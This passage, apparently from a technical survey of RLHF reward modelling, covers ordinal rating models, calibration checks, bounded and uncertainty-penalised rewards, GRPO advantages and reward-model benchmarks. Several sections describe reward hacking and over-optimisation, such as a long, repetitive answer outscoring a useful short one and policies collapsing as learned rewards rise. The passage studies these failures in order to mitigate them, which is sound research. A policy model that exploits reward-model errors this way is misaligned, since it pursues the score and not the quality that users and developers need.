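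Sampling several ratings can recover some of the spread, even when a developer can't see token probabilities. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) drew five ratings per response. In one setting, their average had a correlation of 0.666 with human ratings, compared with 0.635 for a single deterministic rating. Averaging also did better than taking the median or a majority vote, whether or not the judge wrote out its reasoning.

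More recent judges show the same pattern. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested small models on five rating scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. The average of a judge's rating distribution usually agreed better with human ratings than its most probable rating did. Each scale was best for at least one of 30 combinations of model and dataset, so none was a safe default. Liu and colleagues also prove that the average minimises squared error if the judge's probabilities match those of human ratings. Without that match, the average can still improve the ranking, but the proof doesn't justify the distances between averages.

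All these studies measured agreement with people, not the behaviour of a policy trained on the ratings. For training, the main benefit is probably the tie-breaking, since tied responses provide no signal to favour one over the other.

### Saturation and over-optimisation

Expected ratings flatten out near the top category, as in the earlier comparison with regression. Raising the latent reward from 6 to 12, a step larger than the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds, increases the expected rating only from 4.96 to 5.00.

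The labels provide little evidence for increasing a reward from 6 to 12. The model predicts that 97 raters in 100 would choose "very good" at a reward of 6, and that practically all would at 12. Most datasets have only a few ratings per response, too few to show this difference, so rewards in this range come mainly from the network's extrapolation.

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's learned reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. The KL penalty limits it, but not equally for both rewards. With a penalty coefficient of β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

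(starting model's probability) × exp(reward / β).

With β = 1, an error that raises a response's latent reward from 5 to 15 makes the response about 22,000 times as likely relative to others, but only 1.1 times as likely if training uses the expected rating as the reward.

Saturation can't fix every error. If the reward model rates a confident falsehood "very good", the policy still gets almost the full reward for it. A bounded reward only removes most of the incentive to exaggerate whatever feature caused the error. As with regression, it also weakens the incentive to improve very good responses, which is a drawback if many responses reach the top category.

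Expected ratings also flatten at the bottom, so training on them favours risk when responses are poor. A policy that always gets a latent reward of −3 has an expected rating of 1.37. One that gets −1 or −5 with equal probability has the same mean latent reward but an expected rating of 1.66, because a rating can't fall below 1 however harmful the response. The logarithm of a threshold probability avoids this problem. It flattens at the top, but at the bottom it falls by almost one unit for each unit drop in latent reward.

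### Experiments with bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained policies on

σ(r − r(ref)),

where r(ref) is the reward of a reference response from the starting model. This is the probability that the policy's response would beat the reference in a Bradley-Terry model. It has the same form as a threshold probability, with the reference's reward in place of the threshold. In practice, they averaged it over ten references.

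One experiment compared several transformations of the same learned reward by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with the PPO algorithm for one pass through the data. An AI judge compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and scored them on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
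|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Untransformed | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| log σ(r − a high reference reward) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| σ(r − r(ref)) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the inflated rewards. The log-sigmoid result gives reason to doubt the cautious reward suggested above, although Fu and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid with only one reference level, a demanding one.

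The table makes bounding look more beneficial than it is in one respect. The policy trained on the untransformed reward used a KL coefficient of only 0.005 and had already collapsed by the time of the comparison. In separate runs, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the learned reward and improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a limited effect on the best checkpoint (the best saved version of the policy). It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

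The pattern held for some larger models. With the untransformed reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed, while both stayed stable with the bounded reward. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Two of the researchers compared 200 responses from bounded training with reference responses. One preferred the trained policy's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

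Where the sigmoid is steep also matters. A sigmoid that stayed nearly flat until the policy had improved substantially gave lower win rates early on, followed by over-optimisation. Rewarding only the probability of "very good" carries the same risk for a weak policy, because at a latent reward of −3, another unit raises that probability by only 0.007.

The reward model in these experiments learned from choices between two responses. The results are good evidence for bounded rewards in general, but the experiments didn't test expected ratings from an ordered model.

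### Rewards reduced for uncertainty

A bounded reward treats all high scores with equal suspicion, while an uncertainty penalty tries to identify the unreliable ones. One common method trains several reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three ways of combining the models are versions of one formula:

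cautious reward = −β log(average of exp(−r / β)).

This approaches the mean reward as β grows and the lowest reward any model gives as β shrinks. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², it equals m − s² / (2β).

The normal version can be very inaccurate. Suppose eight reward models give a response a reward of 4 and two give it −4, so the mean is 2.4. At β = 10, the exact formula gives 1.81 and the normal version gives 1.83. At β = 0.5, the exact formula gives −3.2 but the normal version gives −9.0, well below the lowest reward any model gave, −4.

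Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient as β, so that the penalty does not have to be chosen separately. But with the coefficient of 0.005 from Fu and colleagues' experiments, λ would be 100, and a standard deviation of 1 would lower a response's reward by 100 units. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients need not be equal, and they report no experiments. Their derivation also has an optimistic counterpart that raises uncertain rewards, so the penalty on uncertainty comes from choosing to guard against a worst case.

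Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested penalties in policy training. Their reward model predicts a normal distribution for each response. They measure uncertainty u as the average overlap between this distribution and those of other responses, and train the policy on m − 10u. An AI judge compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's:

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
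|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley-Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean of five models minus half their variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 54.7% | 960 |

All three ways of combining five models delayed the peak equally, so the penalty can't have caused the delay. The new method's lead is larger, but the table gives no measure of variation between runs. The penalty's weight also mattered. At 0, the method performed much like the single model, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

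The overlap measure can favour the extreme scores that over-optimisation produces, because a response whose mean is far above the others overlaps with them less and so receives a smaller penalty. If every distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and all other responses have the same mean, a response with that mean has an overlap of 1 and a penalty of 10. A response whose mean is 4 higher has an overlap of 0.14 and a penalty of only 1.4. Measuring uncertainty by the standard deviation alone would avoid this, but it did worse in the paper's experiment.

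Caution can also help when a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N raises the chance of selecting a response whose reward is wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which the error bound for cautious selection doesn't depend on N. Cautious selection therefore beats ordinary selection once N is large enough, provided the true quality of its choices keeps rising with N.

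### Rewards relative to a group

Many developers now train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt. Each response's influence on training, its advantage, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This removes the zero point and unit of the reward but not its curvature, so saturation still matters:

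| Latent reward | Advantage from latent reward | Expected rating | Advantage from expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.85 | 4.47 | −1.56 |
| 4 | −0.57 | 4.76 | −0.12 |
| 5 | −0.28 | 4.90 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 1.70 | 5.00 | 1.09 |

With latent rewards, the outlier makes the second-best response's advantage negative. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. A prompt asked for a brief tip, and a long, repetitive answer got a reward of 20 while a useful short one got 8. The group's mean reward was 9, so the useful answer's advantage was negative (−0.15), while the long answer's was +1.66.

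To remedy this, they predict quantiles of the reward, train the policy on the median and give less weight to responses with a wide prediction interval. They report less over-optimisation than with standard GRPO on three datasets. They also prove that the intervals contain the true reward at a chosen rate, but only if new responses resemble those used to calibrate the intervals. This condition fails when the policy drifts towards unusual responses, which is when the intervals are most needed.

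Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo saturation. Four responses with latent rewards of 9, 10, 11 and 12 have expected ratings within 0.002 of each other, but their advantages range from −1.65 to 0.91. This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from bounded rewards under GRPO than under PPO. Their own explanation is that very large rewards destabilise PPO's critic, the network that predicts future rewards, and GRPO has no critic. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it preserves saturation.

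If a judge gives every response in a group the same score, no rescaling can recover a preference among them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that when a reward combines such a score with the chance that a solution works, the reward ranks the responses by that chance alone.

Training on ranks removes the choice between latent reward and expected rating, because both put the responses to a prompt in the same order. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the size of the reward with its rank. On a chat task, its policy reached GRPO's final reward by step 125, and an AI judge preferred the responses from that step to those of the final GRPO policy 53% of the time. On summarisation, the figure was 50%, so the benefit was faster training more than better responses. Ranks also discard how much better one response is than another, so the best response in a group gets the same credit whether it corrects a spelling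 mistake or removes a dangerous error.

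## Checking a fitted rating model

A policy trains on the distances between rewards, so developers need to know whether those distances and the fitted thresholds predict how people rate new responses. Testing this requires ratings that were not used in training. All responses to a prompt should be held out together, because they often resemble each other, and the held-out set should ideally include some raters whose ratings are not in the training data. Developers can then use half of this set to make corrections, such as rescaling the rewards, and the other half for the final test.

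| Check | Sign of failure | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and observed ratings at each reward level | Ratings less extreme than predicted | New responses are as predictable as the training data |
| | Too many ratings at both ends of the scale | Every response has the same noise |
| Held-out log likelihood | No better than predicting the overall frequencies | The reward and its unit are informative about labels |
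| Exact and within-one accuracy, mean absolute error | No better than one constant guess | The reward follows the order of the ratings |
| A separate slope at each threshold | Slopes differ | Proportional odds |
| Thresholds refitted for each rater | Thresholds differ by more than chance | Raters share one scale |
| Thresholds refitted for early and late ratings | Thresholds drift | Standards stay fixed |

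### A calibration table

Suppose a model has thresholds at −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, and 600 held-out ratings are split equally into three groups with rewards near −1, 1 and 3. The table gives percentages.

| Reward | | very bad | bad | ok | good | very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | predicted | 27 | 35 | 26 | 9 | 3 |
| | observed | 12 | 26 | 35 | 19 | 8 |
| 1 | predicted | 5 | 14 | 32 | 32 | 18 |
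| | observed | 4 | 14 | 33 | 31 | 18 |
| 3 | predicted | 1 | 2 | 9 | 26 | 62 |
| | observed | 2 | 6 | 19 | 35 | 38 |

The middle group matches, but ratings in the outer groups are less extreme than predicted. With 200 ratings per group, the 62% figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gap is real. The model ranks the groups correctly but places them too far apart. Moving every reward halfway towards 1 brings all the predictions within about one percentage point of the observed figures. Overfitting often causes this pattern, because a network that has memorised its training labels underestimates the noise in new ones.

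Researchers often summarise such tables with an expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses ten bins for comparisons. Its dataset always puts the preferred item second, so its diagrams cover only half of the range from 0 to 1. Graded comparisons should stay in their original order for this check. If the better response always comes first, "B better" never occurs, and a model that rightly gives it some probability appears miscalibrated.

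A useless model can also have a low calibration error. A model that predicts the overall label frequencies for every response has an error near zero, even though it cannot distinguish one response from another. Merging categories before computing the error hides other faults, because the result no longer depends on how the model divides probability within each merged group. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an error of 5.18% for its best model after grouping the ratings into bad, normal and good.

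### Log likelihood and label accuracy

Held-out log likelihood penalises both wrong probabilities and uninformative ones. In the example, the average loss (the negative log likelihood per rating) is 1.51. Predicting the overall frequencies for every response gives 1.50, so by this measure the model is no better than one that ignores the responses. Moving the rewards halfway towards 1 reduces the loss to 1.41.

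The other measures compare the rater's label with a single predicted label. Exact accuracy is the share of predictions that match the rater's label, within-one accuracy is the share that match or are one category away, and mean absolute error is the average distance between the two labels, measured in categories.

The predicted label can be chosen in two natural ways. Choosing the most probable label maximizes expected exact accuracy. Choosing the label whose interval contains the reward difference minimizes expected absolute error, because that label is the median of the distribution. Afsharrad and colleagues treat the two rules as equivalent, but they can disagree. With seven grades and thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, a reward difference of 1 lies in the interval for "slightly better", but "better" is more probable (0.258 versus 0.245).

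Randomness in the labels also limits accuracy. In the middle group above, no category has a probability above about a third, so even a perfect model would get most labels wrong. Useful reference points for a model's accuracy are the accuracy of always guessing the most common label and how often a second rater gives the same label.

### Testing proportional odds

The calibration table also provides a quick test of proportional odds. Between the lowest and highest groups, the observed share of ratings above "very bad" rises from 88% to 98%, an increase of 1.90 in the log odds. The increases at the other three thresholds are almost the same (1.95, 1.99 and 1.95), so the assumption holds here, even though the model predicted an increase of 4 at each threshold. If the increases were 3 at the bottom and 0.5 at the top, the reward would separate bad responses from passable ones but hardly distinguish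 good from very good.

For a formal test, developers can freeze the rewards and compare an ordered logit with one free slope to a version with a separate slope for each threshold. With five categories, the second version has three extra parameters. If the true slope is the same at every threshold, twice the gain in log likelihood exceeds 7.8 only about 5% of the time. Several ratings from the same person are not independent, which makes false alarms more common, and in a large dataset even trivial differences between the slopes push the result past 7.8. The size of these differences therefore matters more than the test result.

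The test is worth repeating with features such as length, because the slopes for the reward may be equal on average even if raters penalise long answers only when choosing between "good" and "very good".

### Refitting by rater and by time

Refitting the thresholds for each rater while keeping the rewards fixed shows whether raters use the scale in the same way. A rater whose thresholds are all higher by a similar amount is stricter than the others. A rater whose outer thresholds alone are further out avoids the end categories. Neither difference is a reason to doubt the shared reward. A slope that is near zero or negative is a reason to doubt it, because that rater's ratings do not rise with the reward.

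The same method can detect drift over time. Suppose the threshold for "good" is 1.0 in the first half of the sessions and 1.6 in the second. A response with reward 1.3 is then rated "good" or better 57% of the time in the first half and 43% in the second. An improving policy also changes the mix of labels, but it should not move the thresholds if the rewards are right.

One person's ratings are rarely enough to detect drift in the thresholds. In the user study by Kharyal and colleagues, each participant gave 100 ratings per robot. If these are split into halves of 50, each threshold estimate has a standard error of at least 0.28, and the difference between the halves has a standard error of at least 0.4. An apparent drift of 0.6 in one person's ratings could easily be chance, so developers need to pool the estimate across raters. They also need to record any changes to the scale. Kharyal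 and colleagues' method merges the lowest categories as the policy improves, so a rating of 2 means different things early and late in training unless someone converts the old labels.

### Learning thresholds jointly or afterwards

As described earlier, Afsharrad and colleagues compared joint training with fitting thresholds to a frozen soft-label model. Their comparison also included models trained with the margin and scaled losses. The table adds those results and exact accuracy on the HelpSteer2 training pairs. The test set had 448 pairs.

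| Training | Exact, training pairs | Exact, test | Within one, test | Mean absolute error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, thresholds afterwards | 27.2% | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.667 |
| Margin loss, thresholds afterwards | 29.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.181 |
| Soft labels, thresholds afterwards | 14.7% | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.725 |
| Joint training | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.060 |

The joint model's lead in exact accuracy is far larger than its standard error of about 2 points, but the other three results are suspiciously poor. About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have a grade of zero, so always answering "about the same" would have an exact accuracy of about 22%, higher than all three. This guess is never more than three grades off, so its mean absolute error would be at most about 2.34, yet the scaled model's is 2.667.

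A fault in the fitting seems a more likely explanation than a limit of fitting thresholds after the reward model is trained. The procedure left the frozen rewards unscaled, the problem noted earlier for soft labels. It also used pairs that the reward models had already trained on, where reward differences are probably larger and more often in the right direction than on new pairs. Finally, it ran for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, so if each epoch made a single update, the thresholds may not have moved far from their starting values.

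*WildReward* (2026) used a better procedure to calibrate its reward model, which was trained by ordinal regression. It fitted a slope and a constant to the reward differences on half of a benchmark's pairs, and measured a calibration error below 3% on the other half. The test covered only predictions of which response was better. A fair version of Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison would fit the slope and all the thresholds on held-out pairs.

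The joint model's exact accuracy falls from 60.2% on training pairs to 29.7% on new ones, so it has probably memorised many grades. Its probabilities for new pairs may also be overconfident, like those in the calibration table above. The paper reports no held-out log likelihoods or calibration tables for grades, which would show whether they are.

The paper's main text also gives accuracies of about 55% for exact matches and 85% for predictions within one grade. According to the appendix, these are for a Llama model on validation data from HelpSteer3, a different dataset. The researchers used validation data to choose which saved version of each model to keep, which can make such figures slightly optimistic.

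### Error margins and the unit of reward

When a reward model ranks a pair wrongly, the error margin is the rejected response's reward minus the chosen one's. Afsharrad and colleagues compared a plain Bradley-Terry model with their symmetric ordered model on RewardBench. Errors fell from 433 to 282, the mean margin from 3.827 to 0.501, and the largest margin from about 20 to about 2.5. They conclude that the ordered model's mistakes are less frequent and much less severe.

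The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement, at least for this pair of training runs, because rescaling the rewards cannot change how many errors there are. A change of scale could, however, explain almost all of the drop in margins, including the missing long tail. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 7.6 would reduce the mean margin to 0.50 and the largest to 2.6 without changing any ranking.

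Different units are likely here, because only the ordered model had the threshold penalty, which shrinks rewards.

Both models assume logistic noise of the same size, so their margins correspond to probabilities. On a misranked pair, a margin of 3.8 means the model gives the wrong response a 98% probability of being preferred, and a margin of 0.5 means 62%. But a model that gave the two responses in every pair nearly equal rewards would also have tiny error margins. A fair comparison has to include the pairs each model ranks correctly, for example by comparing the average log loss over all pairs. Dividing each model's margins by the standard deviation of its reward differences would show whether its errors are large relative to its other margins. This relative size is what matters if policy training rescales the rewards, as GRPO does.

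### Shifted and random labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the symmetric model with HelpSteer2 labels altered in two ways. In the test mentioned earlier, they moved each altered label up or down by one grade at random. In a harsher test, they replaced each altered label with a grade drawn uniformly from all seven. The table gives overall benchmark percentages.

| Labels altered | RewardBench, shifted | RM-Bench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, random |
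|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

The paper calls the first kind "systematic shift noise" and says that the learned thresholds correct for the bias. But the shifts go both ways with equal probability, so there is hardly any bias to correct. A better explanation is that the shifts never reverse a preference ("A slightly better" becomes either "about the same" or "A better"), and both benchmarks check only which response has the higher reward.

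The researchers also found that shifting the training labels barely changed accuracy on unaltered validation grades. This fits the same explanation, since upward and downward shifts average out near the original grade. The extra noise should still make the predicted distributions too wide for the original labels, which would lower the held-out log likelihood. To test for systematic bias, one could make every grade from certain raters one step stronger and check whether the refitted thresholds recover the change.

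Random replacement is more damaging because it reverses three in seven of the clear preferences whose labels are replaced. Replacing 25% of labels this way therefore reverses about 11% of clear preferences. According to the paper, performance then matches the unaltered baseline. This is true on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points.

### What pairwise accuracy cannot measure

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy by whether reward differences have the right sign, so, as with RewardBench, it doesn't measure their size. For example, multiplying all rewards by ten raises a predicted preference of 88% to almost 100% but leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the thresholds, so a model with badly wrong thresholds could still rank first on a leaderboard.

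For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, recommends testing reward models for calibration and downstream behaviour as well as held-out accuracy. Calibration tests need a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark but excluded two models trained with quantile regression, because their outputs don't have the meaning such a rule requires. It shows results only for the ten best-calibrated models, so little can be inferred from them about a typical model.

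One part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests distances between rewards, using 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several correct answers. A model's score depends partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Changing the unit of reward doesn't affect this comparison, but stretching one end of the scale can. This part tests only a few distances between clear-cut answers and doesn't test the thresholds between rating categories.

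### Whether benchmarks predict trained policies

Malik and colleagues also tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in use. They generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks and used each of 113 reward models to select the best one. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selections was 0.87. Pairwise accuracy should be informative for this use because selection depends only on how a model ranks responses.

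The results were different for policy training. The researchers used PPO to train policies on 17 of the reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results to some extent, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about level with a DPO policy that averaged 60.3. Results were much worse if the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts, even when its benchmark score was high. The researchers used the score of the best saved version of each policy, so their results provide little evidence about over-optimisation later in training.

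Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The learned reward rose when either model was used to train a policy, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, and the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

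Across the reward models tested, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality. A stricter score, which also required the model's reasons to match a reference, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The published figures are consistent with a calculation over only seven models, and RRM-32B accounts for most of the contrast. Without it, the correlation for plain accuracy rises to between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy was a reasonable guide among the other six models, but it didn't identify RRM-32B as the one that would ruin its policy. The stricter score can't be used on a scalar rating model, which gives no reasons.

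Benchmarks also use the wrong responses for this purpose. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that policy training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's own responses, so accuracy measured on other text may mislead. Developers can address this by doing a short training run, collecting human ratings of the policy's responses at several stages, and repeating the calibration table for each stage. This would reveal over-optimisation, and the new ratings would show where the reward model is wrong.
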